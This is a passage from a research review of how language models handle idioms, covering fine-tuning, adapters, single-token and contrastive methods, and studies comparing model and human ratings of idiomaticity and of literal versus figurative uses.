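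Paraphrase training slightly lowered the correlations on reversed phrases in many layers of most models. Sentiment training raised BERT's correlations for every kind of vector tested, apart from small losses in some later layers. The highest correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.39, and the sharpest rise was at the start marker in the fourth layer. In RoBERTa, both kinds of training worsened the correlations. Results on the controlled paraphrase test stayed close to chance throughout.

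The paraphrase data may have been too easy to teach composition. Their creators had made many of the pairs by swapping words, and Yu and Ettinger noticed that sentences whose words had moved only a short distance were more often paraphrases. They expressed this as

relative distance = positions moved by the first swapped word / length of the longer sentence

A simple classifier given only this number was 71% accurate, compared with 80 to 91% for the trained models. Interpreting this gap also requires the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, which could be close to 71% if most pairs are not paraphrases. But BERT's vectors hardly changed during the paraphrase training, which also suggests that it could do the task without learning much about meaning.

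These results show that further training on two particular datasets did not solve the problem. Neither dataset was about idioms, and Yu and Ettinger measured similarity between phrases without considering how idiomatic the phrases were.

### Training BART on dictionary definitions

Zeng and Bhat trained a model directly on idioms. They first examined the idiom vectors of BART, a transformer that reads a text and writes out a new version. The idioms closest to "see red" were "see the light" and "see stars", which share the word "see" but have different meanings.

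To measure this, they sorted 129 idioms into 20 groups by meaning, such as anger and death, and had a program divide the idioms' vectors into 20 clusters. Homogeneity, which is 1 if every cluster contains idioms from only one group, was 0.45 for BART. MPNet, a model that produces sentence vectors, scored 0.68 when given the idioms' dictionary definitions.

Zeng and Bhat kept BART's own weights fixed and added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could train separately. The training had three parts:

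- BART had to restore a whole idiom from the rest of its sentence.
- BART had to restore other hidden words with the idiom in view, including the definition in sentences such as "When people say hit the sack, they mean …".
- The training raised the cosine between each idiom's vector and MPNet's vector for its definition.

With all three, homogeneity rose to 0.65, and the idioms closest to "see red" became "go spare", "fly off the handle" and "do someone's head in". A variant of the adapter also raised accuracy on span detection (marking which words in a sentence belong to a figurative idiom) from 50.8% to 76.3%.

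The gain in span detection is weak evidence that the adapter captures what idioms mean. When Zeng and Bhat replaced MPNet's definition vectors with BART's own, span detection was still 74.6% accurate, but homogeneity was only 0.47. The adapter can evidently learn where idioms begin and end without grouping them by meaning. Homogeneity is more relevant, but it partly reflects the training objective, since the adapter had learned to move these idioms towards their definitions.

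Zeng and Bhat say that the adapter can't generalize to idioms it was not trained on, and doubt that any practical method could. They reason that each idiom has its own origin and metaphor, so a model has to learn its meaning separately. This argument is convincing for "kick the bucket" but less convincing for idioms whose words suggest part of their meaning. Better performance on unseen idioms of that kind than on unseen opaque ones would be some evidence that a trained model is sensitive to degrees of idiomaticity, but Zeng and Bhat did not test this. Their training also moves every idiom's representation towards its definition in the same way, however transparent the idiom is.

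### One token for each idiom

Another repair replaces an idiom's words with a single new token, so that the model has no component words to follow. A shared task, in which research teams compete on the same data, tested this on sentence similarity. Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 2*, describe the rules. Take a sentence about becoming a "guinea pig", a copy with the correct paraphrase "test subject", and a copy with the wrong paraphrase "pig". A model that understands the phrase should satisfy two conditions:

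sim(original, correct) = 1

sim(original, wrong) = sim(correct, wrong)

The score is the rank correlation between the similarities a model produces and the similarities these rules require. It is not a correlation with human ratings of idiomaticity.

The organisers' baseline was multilingual BERT with a new token for each phrase. The tokens started with random vectors and received no further pre-training, so they carried hardly any meaning. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite earlier work in which even such tokens improved the representation of sentences with idioms, so the component words could harm the representation more than a nearly meaningless placeholder did.

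Phelps (2022), in *drsphelps at SemEval-2022 Task 2*, used BERTRAM to give the tokens better vectors. The same method also improved the results of Garcia and colleagues' substitution tests. BERTRAM learns to reproduce a model's existing vectors for common words from their spelling and a few example passages, and can then create vectors for new items. The score rose from 0.23 to 0.40 on sentences with idioms and from 0.83 to 0.86 on ordinary sentences. Phelps also replaced multilingual BERT with a separate model for each language, which may account for some of the improvement.

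The method doesn't need labelled examples of an idiom, but someone has to list the idiom in advance and collect passages that contain it. Phelps used 150 passages per idiom, though most of the improvement came from the first 15. The quality of the passages also mattered. Automatically collected passages for "fish story" included literal stories about fish and a film title. Choosing the passages by hand raised the score for "panda car" from 0.40 to 0.85 but lowered it for "eager beaver" from 0.49 to 0.35.

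Representing each phrase with a token that has a random vector amounts to assuming that every phrase is completely opaque, which is wrong for one like "mailing list". BERTRAM's vectors could in principle reflect degrees of idiomaticity, since they draw on both the component words and the contexts. In Garcia and colleagues' tests, they brought BERT somewhat closer to human compositionality ratings.

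The shared task could have provided a better test because, for English and Portuguese, the organisers chose about ten phrases from each one-point band of the 0-to-5 compositionality scale. But their main results combine the bands, so they don't show whether the gains were larger for opaque phrases than for transparent ones.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training changes the vectors by comparing examples. *Enhancing Idiomatic Representation in Multiple Languages via an Adaptive Contrastive Triplet Loss* (2024) uses groups of three: an anchor, a positive example with the same meaning and a negative example with a different one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

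L = max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m, 0)

The paper defines d as cosine similarity, but the formula works only if d is a distance, such as 1 minus the cosine. The margin m sets how much closer the positive example has to be.

Suppose a model gives "eager beaver" a cosine of 0.80 with "hard worker" and 0.85 with "restless rodent", so the distances are 0.20 and 0.15. With a margin of 0.10, the loss is 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.15, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If the cosines become 0.90 and 0.70, the same calculation gives 0.10 − 0.30 + 0.10 = −0.10. Negative results count as zero loss, so this triplet no longer changes the model.

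The training signal directly targets the failure found in substitution tests, but it isn't graded. Training treats each example as either having the same meaning or not, and applies one margin to all phrases. A margin that varied with human ratings might teach a model something about degrees of idiomaticity.

In the shared task, the YNU-HPCC team combined a triplet loss with another contrastive loss. It scored 0.43 on sentences with idioms when it could train on idiom data, the best result in that setting, and 0.29 when it could not. But Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues report that their baseline reached 0.40 with the same kind of data and no contrastive loss. The test phrases were new, so training on some idioms does seem to help with others. YNU-HPCC's score on ordinary sentences was lower with idiom training, though (0.66 against 0.71). Phelps found a similar trade-off during development,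 where longer training on idioms kept improving the idiom score while the score for ordinary sentences fell.

### Finding the same meaning in different words

The newest and broadest test covers 24 embedding models with up to 9 billion parameters, including recent ones based on Qwen3 and Llama. Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026), in *IdioLink*, built a search task around 107 English idioms that people also use literally. Each idiom has 100 short documents:

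| Type of document | Number per idiom |
|---|---|
| The phrase used literally | 40 |
| The phrase used figuratively | 20 |
| A figurative document with a plain explanation in place of the idiom | 20 |
| A separate text that expresses the same idea without the idiom | 20 |

A model given a sentence that uses the idiom figuratively should rank the 60 documents with the figurative meaning above all others. If the sentence uses the idiom literally, the model should rank the 40 literal documents first. The main measure, R-Precision, is the percentage of correct documents among the top 60 for figurative uses or the top 40 for literal ones.

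With ordinary sentence vectors and no special instructions, the models scored between 2.9% and 37.5%. BM25, a standard search method that only matches words, scored 36.0%, and just one of the 24 models scored higher. Golan Hashiloni and colleagues improved most models' scores by averaging only the vectors of the idiom's tokens within the sentence, and by adding an instruction to look for the same meaning. With both changes, the best model, InstructOR-xl, scored 59.1%.

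They also trained five models with a contrastive loss. The training data covered 22 idioms, and the negative examples included the same idiom with its other meaning. The test used 75 different idioms. The table gives R-Precision without instructions and includes BM25 for comparison. For BM25, "idiom only" means the search query was the idiom without its sentence.

| Model | Untrained, whole sentence | Untrained, idiom only | Trained, whole sentence | Trained, idiom only |
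|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 18.3 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 51.8 |
| E5-base | 20.0 | 30.2 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Drama-1B | 19.7 | 52.0 | 50.3 | 60.7 |
| BGE-M3 | 22.5 | 30.1 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 15.7 | 28.4 | 46.0 | 51.3 |
| BM25 | 36.0 | 49.2 | – | – |

E5-base went from 20.0% to 55.4% on idioms that were not in its training data. This is the clearest evidence that a gain can carry over to unseen idioms, and it seems to contradict Zeng and Bhat's pessimism.

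But a system can score well here without representing what any idiom means. Suppose it ranks the 60 documents that contain the phrase above all others, in random order. For a figurative query, 20 of its top 60 would be correct, or 33%. For a literal query, about two-thirds of its top 40 would be correct. With equal numbers of each query, the average would be 50%, almost exactly what BM25 gets from the idiom alone. If the system also distinguished literal from figurative uses perfectly, it would score 33% on figurative queries and 100% on literal ones, an average of 67%, without connecting any idiom to a paraphrase. No model reached 67%, with or without training.

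Much of the gain may therefore come from the models learning to focus on the phrase and ignore the topic. The documents cover ten subjects, such as sport and medicine, and the vector for a whole sentence about sport is likely to resemble those for other sentences about sport. Drama-1B's score rose from 19.7% to 52.0% without any training because the researchers isolated the idiom's tokens. Separate scores for the documents that don't contain the idiom would show how much the training taught the models about meaning.

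IdioLink also counts each document as relevant or irrelevant, so a model would lose no points for treating all 107 idioms as equally opaque.

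## Whether larger conversational models are sensitive to degree

A researcher can ask a conversational model to rate how idiomatic "gravy train" is. For many commercial models this is the only practical test, because their makers don't release the models' internal vectors. The ratings are a different kind of evidence from measurements of those vectors.

### What a stated rating can show

A correlation between a model's vectors and human ratings shows that the model contains information about idiomaticity, but the model may never use it. Word probabilities do show what a model uses, but they depend heavily on how fixed a phrase's wording is. A model can rate phrases accurately only if its information about idiomaticity affects its output, so accurate ratings would answer the objection that only the researcher's formula extracts that information.

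Accurate ratings from a model wouldn't show where the information came from. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen many texts that describe "kick the bucket" as opaque, and may have seen the published ratings. It could also work out an answer when asked, by recalling that the idiom means "die" and comparing that with the meanings of the separate words. People may do something similar, since Libben and Titone found that decomposability helped only in a task that required an explicit judgement about meaning. A model could therefore rate idioms well even if their degree of idiomaticity didn't affect how it processes them in ordinary text.

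Mi and colleagues argue that human ratings draw on everything a person brings to language, so the ratings reveal little about what exposure to usage alone can teach. This was one reason they used vectors and word probabilities instead. Ratings from a conversational model have a similar drawback, because its developers train it on instructions after it has learned to predict text.

There is also more than one way to turn an answer into a number. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), GPT-4o rated how concrete 62,889 expressions are on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded the most probable rating and also a weighted average,

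rating = Σ r · p(r)

where p(r) is the probability the model gives to the answer r. If a model gave 2 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4, the first method would yield 2 and the second 2.4. The weighted average is better suited to questions of degree, because whole numbers leave many phrases tied. GPT-4o's estimates could still be off in absolute terms. It gave "blind spot" 3.17, while the human average was 2.7. The researchers therefore suggest comparing ranks instead of raw scores, which Spearman's ρ already does.

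### Direct ratings of idioms and metaphors

*When ChatGPT-4o Is (Less) Human-Like* asked GPT-4o to rate multiword units for idiomaticity, meaningfulness and the plausibility of the events they describe. All three sets of ratings correlated significantly with human ratings. The correlation was lowest for plausibility and about equally high for the other two. The paper then used GPT-4o's idiomaticity and meaningfulness ratings to repeat the statistical analysis of a 2020 study by Jolsvai and colleagues, and the results were nothing like the original ones.

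These two findings are compatible. Suppose a is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, and b is the correlation between people's ratings and something else, such as reading time. The correlation between the model's ratings and reading time can then be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a model's scores correlate at 0.8 with human ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.3 with a measure of how people process phrases, the correlation between the model's scores and the processing measure can be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. A model can therefore agree closely with human ratings and still miss the part of them that predicts how people process phrases.

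For a study of language learners, *High ceilings and ingenuine allies*, O'Reilly, Onysko and colleagues (2025) needed transparency ratings for 100 difficult English idioms, such as "bang the drum" (to promote something). They had no human norms that covered them all, so they asked GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 5 how clear each idiom's meaning is from its words. When they repeated the ratings several weeks later, the two sets correlated at 0.70.

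GPT-4o's judgments of transparency are fairly stable, given how little individual people agree about it. But stable judgments can still be wrong, and without human transparency ratings for these idioms, nobody can tell whether GPT-4o orders them as people would.

Indirect evidence suggests that the ratings measure something real. O'Reilly and colleagues asked 94 Canadian students who were native English speakers and 88 Austrian students to explain the idioms. For each standard deviation increase in GPT-4o's transparency rating, the native speakers scored 6.7 percentage points higher and the Austrians 3.8. Familiarity mattered far more. After controlling for the other factors, native speakers scored about 42 points higher on idioms they said they knew.

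Transparency should help people most when they have to guess an idiom's meaning, but the regression implies that it raised native speakers' scores by about 9 points for idioms they knew and only 4 for idioms they didn't. This doesn't fit the idea that GPT-4o's ratings measure transparency. Perhaps the unfamiliar idioms were so hard that clearer words rarely helped. GPT-4o's ratings may also partly reflect how well known an idiom's meaning is, as human ratings do. Kim and colleagues' results raise the same suspicion, since GPT-4o gave higher compositionality ratings to idioms it had understood.

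Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, tested more models and broke the judgement into parts. They took 300 two-word metaphors that 164 native speakers had rated and gave them to eight models, from the 15-billion-parameter Apriel-1.5 to the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025). Many of the metaphors are also idioms, such as "cold feet" and "night owl". Two of the five properties come close to idiomaticity:

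- **Metaphoricity** is how figurative the whole expression seems, from 1 to 7. "Couch potato" averaged 6.32 among people and "fan brush" 1.48.
- **Constituency** is where the figurative meaning lies, from −3 (the first word) to 3 (the second). It is mostly in "brilliant" in "brilliant student" and in "bird" in "early bird", while "smoking gun" divides it equally.

Constituency resembles the distinction behind Mel’čuk's classes, because a rater has to decide which words keep their ordinary meanings. The models matched people best on familiarity and metaphoricity. They did worse on constituency, concreteness and aptness (how well the figurative word suits what it describes). These models seem to recognise that "early bird" is figurative more easily than they identify "bird" as the reason.

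Pissani and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that familiarity and metaphoricity rely on how often words occur together, while the other properties require reasoning about how the two words relate. This is plausible for familiarity but less clear for metaphoricity, which they say elsewhere in the paper depends on context. However, people also gave more familiar expressions higher metaphoricity ratings, so a model that tracked only familiarity would get some of those ratings right.

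The human ratings may also explain part of the gap. About 25 people rated each expression for the other properties, but only about 10 rated it for constituency, so the constituency averages are noisier.

### Italian idioms with literal continuations

Pagliai's *(Don’t) Take This Literally* tests whether properties related to degree affect a model's judgements when the model isn't asked about them. It uses 16 Italian idioms that Pagliai had already tested on people. Half scored high and half low on the Potential Idiomatic Ambiguity (PIA) index, which combines an idiom's decomposability, its transparency and the plausibility of its literal meaning.

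Each item was a short dialogue. In one version of an item, the first speaker is nervous about crossing busy streets in Tokyo with a four-year-old daughter, and the second replies that anyone taking her by hand needs a firm grip. The idiom *prendere per mano* ("take by hand"), which has a high PIA, is literal here. In the other version, the first speaker has to guide a child with learning disabilities through basic maths. The reply is the same, but the idiom is now figurative, and the mention of a firm grip makes it a play on words.

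*Fare acqua da tutte le parti* ("make water from all sides") has a low PIA. In one dialogue, the second speaker recommends large buckets for a burst pipe, and in the other, for a doctoral project that isn't working. Participants rated how acceptable such replies were on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated literal replies as more acceptable after high-PIA idioms in both kinds of dialogue.

Pagliai gave the same task to two OpenAI models from 2025, running each 42 times per idiom and context to match the number of human participants. GPT-5 mini ran with low and high reasoning effort, and GPT-4.1 mini ran at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary.

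| | Literal dialogues | Wordplay dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings (ρ) | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.44 to 0.62 |
| Effect of PIA on people | Higher ratings for high-PIA idioms | Higher ratings for high-PIA idioms |
| Effect of PIA on the models | Same direction as in people, but exaggerated in GPT-4.1 mini | Weaker than in people, or absent |

GPT-5 mini also gave higher ratings than people did in the literal dialogues, whatever the idiom. A statistical model of all the ratings confirmed that the effect of PIA depended on both the kind of dialogue and the rater.

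The wordplay dialogues reveal more than the literal ones. In a literal dialogue, a model can do well by judging whether the reply makes sense as a description of a street or a leaking pipe. Wordplay works only if the literal picture fits the figurative meaning, so decomposability and transparency should matter there. People were sensitive to these properties in the wordplay dialogues, but the models were much less so. A model's ratings still correlated with people's at up to 0.62, which is why Pagliai warns against treating such correlations as evidence that models and people interpret idioms in the same way.

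Sixteen idioms are very few for a correlation. If each coefficient is based on 16 items, ρ has to reach about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval for a ρ of 0.62 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.85. The apparent drop from literal dialogues to wordplay could be chance. Running the models 42 times measures the same 16 idioms more precisely, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few. At temperature 0, the 42 answers should be nearly identical anyway.

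PIA is also an imperfect measure of degree of idiomaticity. Literal plausibility is one of its three components, but an opaque idiom can have a plausible literal reading, as "kick the bucket" does. The comparison also can't show a gradient, because it sorts idioms into only two groups, high and low. Still, this is the only one of these experiments that tests whether idioms' properties influence a model's judgement of something else, and in wordplay the influence was weak.

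### Similar ratings but different similarities

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, looked for differences that a simple correlation might hide. They had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences in six categories, including idioms ("Just bite the bullet"), sarcasm and Gen Z slang ("This food is gas"). Half were altered versions that had lost the relevant feature, such as "eat the bullet". Each sentence came with 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning, answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

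Bollepally and colleagues compared people and models in two ways. The first was to average the ratings of all the sentences in a category, which leaves 40 numbers for people and 40 for the model, and to correlate the two sets. The second kept the sentences separate. They calculated the distance between every two sentences i and j from their ratings r on each question k,

d(i, j) = √ Σₖ (rᵢₖ − rⱼₖ)²

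and then correlated the model's distances with people's. A high correlation means that sentences people rated alike also received similar ratings from the model. The table gives the overall results for the more detailed of two prompts.

| Model | Correlation of average ratings | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B (2024) | 0.69 | 0.49 |
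| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Agreement was lower for distances than for average ratings in every model. Bollepally and colleagues report that people and models differed especially on idioms and slang. They conclude that models can give human-like ratings while organising the sentences differently.

Only the distances are relevant to degrees of idiomaticity, because averaging over a category removes the differences between individual idioms. But the distances are a very indirect measure. Bollepally and colleagues call this a comparison of representations, but they calculated the distances from the ratings and did not examine the models' internal vectors. The questions they quote are mostly about tone and relevance, so "Break a leg today!" and "That's the last straw" could be far apart because one is cheerful and the other exasperated, even if they are equally opaque.

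It is also unclear how closely the models could have agreed with the students. Bollepally and colleagues set a ceiling by dividing the students at random into two groups and comparing the groups' distances. They report correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 for one experiment and 0.75 to 0.85 for the other, although the experiments differed only in the prompt given to the models. If the lower figures are right, GPT-4 was close to the ceiling in some categories, where its correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.85.

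Larger models did not clearly do better. Gemma 3 27B (2025) and Gemma 4 31B (2026) improved on Gemma 2 9B for average ratings of idioms, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.79, but their distances for idioms remained a relatively poor match. In other categories, the correlation of distances for slang rose from 0.43 to 0.69 between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, while the correlation for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that size makes little difference. But the three models belong to different generations, and the two newest are almost the same size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

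None of these tests of degree includes a leading model from late 2026. GPT-5 mini is a small version of a 2025 model, and Gemma 4 31B is much smaller than the largest models available, so neither is a good guide to what the strongest current models can do. A researcher could easily test this directly by asking a current model to rate the 280 noun compounds in He and colleagues' dataset and calculating ρ separately for the idiomatic, partly compositional and compositional ones. Since a recent model may have seen the published ratings, the test should also include compounds that people rated after its training ended.

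### Telling literal from figurative uses

Most idiom tests for conversational models measure whether a model can tell if an expression is literal or figurative in a particular sentence, rather than its sensitivity to degrees of idiomaticity. Their results are useful here mainly because they show how much a model's knowledge of an idiom affects its reading of the sentence.

*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) introduces DICE, a dataset in which each expression keeps the same form in its literal and figurative uses. In earlier datasets, literal uses often changed the idiom's form, as in "He kicked the tin bucket angrily", so a model could spot them from the grammar. In DICE, "against the grain" appears both in a sentence about sanding wood and in one about reluctantly giving in. The dataset has 402 expressions and 2,066 sentences, half literal and half figurative.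 GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences and linguists checked them, while the figurative ones came from existing datasets.

Mi and colleagues left compositional and partly compositional compounds, such as "noble gas", out of DICE because their literal meanings are hard to override. DICE therefore covers only the idiomatic end of the scale.

They scored the models at three levels of strictness. Accuracy is the share of sentences a model labels correctly. Lenient consistency is scored separately for an expression's literal and figurative sentences, and a model gets credit for either set only if it labels every sentence in that set correctly. Strict consistency requires the model to label all of the expression's sentences correctly. The table shows averages over three versions of the prompt, none of which included an example.

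| Model | Accuracy | All figurative sentences right | All literal sentences right | Every sentence right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 88.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 87.0% | 81.8% | 72.6% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 84.3% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 75.5% | 82.6% | 44.4% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 69.6% | 93.2% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

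The older models were heavily biased towards figurative readings. Llama 2 70B got every figurative sentence right for 93% of the expressions but every literal sentence right for only 25%. The larger Llama 3 models and GPT-4o were much more balanced.

Some fall from accuracy to strict consistency is inevitable, though Mi and colleagues take it as a sign that models rely on shallow cues and make little use of context. Each expression has about five sentences, so a model that labelled each sentence correctly with probability 0.885, independently of the others, would get all of them right for about 53% of expressions (0.885 to the power of 5.14). Llama 3.1 405B did so for 60%. Its errors were, if anything, more concentrated in particular expressions than they would be by chance, as one would expect if it handled some idioms well and others badly.

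The effect of the prompt is better evidence of fragility. The three versions of the prompt differed only in wording, yet GPT-4o's strict score had a standard deviation of almost 10 points across them. Adding one worked example raised its average from 48.6% to 63.5%.

Mi and colleagues also tested whether models do better on sentences they find probable. The likelihood of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

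P(sentence) = Π p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

Accuracy rose with likelihood in the Llama models, most clearly on literal sentences in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. In the Flan-T5 models, an older Google family, the relationship was negative or negligible. An idiom's frequency had no consistent effect on overall accuracy in nine of the 13 models. With more frequent idioms, models tended to be better at recognising literal uses but worse at figurative ones, so the effects cancelled out.

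The likelihood result suggests that the Llama models depend partly on how typical a sentence is. But DICE controls only the form of the idiom, not the rest of the sentence. The figurative sentences average 28 words and come from real texts, while the literal ones average 15 and come from GPT-4. Any comparison between the two therefore mixes differences in meaning with differences in style and length.

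Newer models still have trouble with literal uses. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects, not including English. Native speakers wrote a sentence using each idiom figuratively and, where possible, another using it literally. GPT-5 drafted matching dialogues, which the speakers revised. Models then chose the phrase's meaning from four options, which included the correct figurative meaning and the correct literal one.

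Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) answered 75.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 (2025) 74.4%. These are averages, and accuracy differed widely between figurative and literal uses. In the table, the high-resource languages, which have plenty of digital text, are Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the low-resource languages include Yoruba, Kazakh and Tamil. The last column gives the percentage of figurative answers minus the percentage of literal ones in a separate test with no context.

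| Model | High-resource, figurative | High-resource, literal | Low-resource, figurative | Low-resource, literal | Preference for figurative meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 40.2% | 94.8% | 52.9% | +79.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 35.2% | 86.7% | 58.9% | +54.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.9% | 43.8% | 76.4% | 53.3% | +57.4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4% | 67.0% | 35.7% | 60.1% | −2.1 |

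GPT-5.2's trouble with literal uses in Chinese and Russian more likely comes from having learned the idioms too well than from an inability to interpret simple literal sentences. Without any context, it picked the right figurative meaning for 97.8% of idioms in high-resource languages and 84.0% in low-resource ones, and it did better on literal uses in the languages where it got fewer idioms right. Mixtral, which had no preference for figurative meanings, was the best at literal uses. The languages also differ in other ways, so comparing them is only suggestive, but the pattern fits Oh and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.2 1B begins to retrieve a figurative meaning even in a literal context.

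The wording of the question may have contributed, because "What does the phrase mean?" sounds like a request for a dictionary definition, even after a sentence that uses the phrase literally. Almheiri and colleagues also note that they wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, so the literal option doesn't always suit the sentence, especially in Japanese. That could partly explain why models did better with dialogues than with sentences. The gap was largest in low-resource languages, where GPT-5.2 scored 77.1% with dialogues and 68.5% with sentences. However, native speakers averaged 94% on the same questions for a sample of idioms from nine of the languages, compared with 81% for the better commercial model in each language.

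AdMIRe, a shared task at SemEval-2025, tested a similar ability with images. Systems had to rank five images by how well each matched the meaning of a noun compound in a given sentence. The ranking measures degrees of fit between an image and a meaning, so a system could order the images correctly without any information about which compounds are more idiomatic.

Almheiri and colleagues' dataset could support a test of degree with little extra work, because native speakers also labelled each idiom as decomposable or not and rated its familiarity and literal plausibility. The main results don't separate decomposable idioms from the rest. If GPT-5.2 relied partly on the meanings of the words, it should recognise the figurative meanings of decomposable idioms more often than those of equally familiar non-decomposable ones. This difference would be easiest to detect in the low-resource languages,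 because GPT-5.2 already scores close to 100% in the others. A weak result would be hard to interpret, because the labels have only two values and Almheiri and colleagues haven't reported how far the speakers agreed on them.
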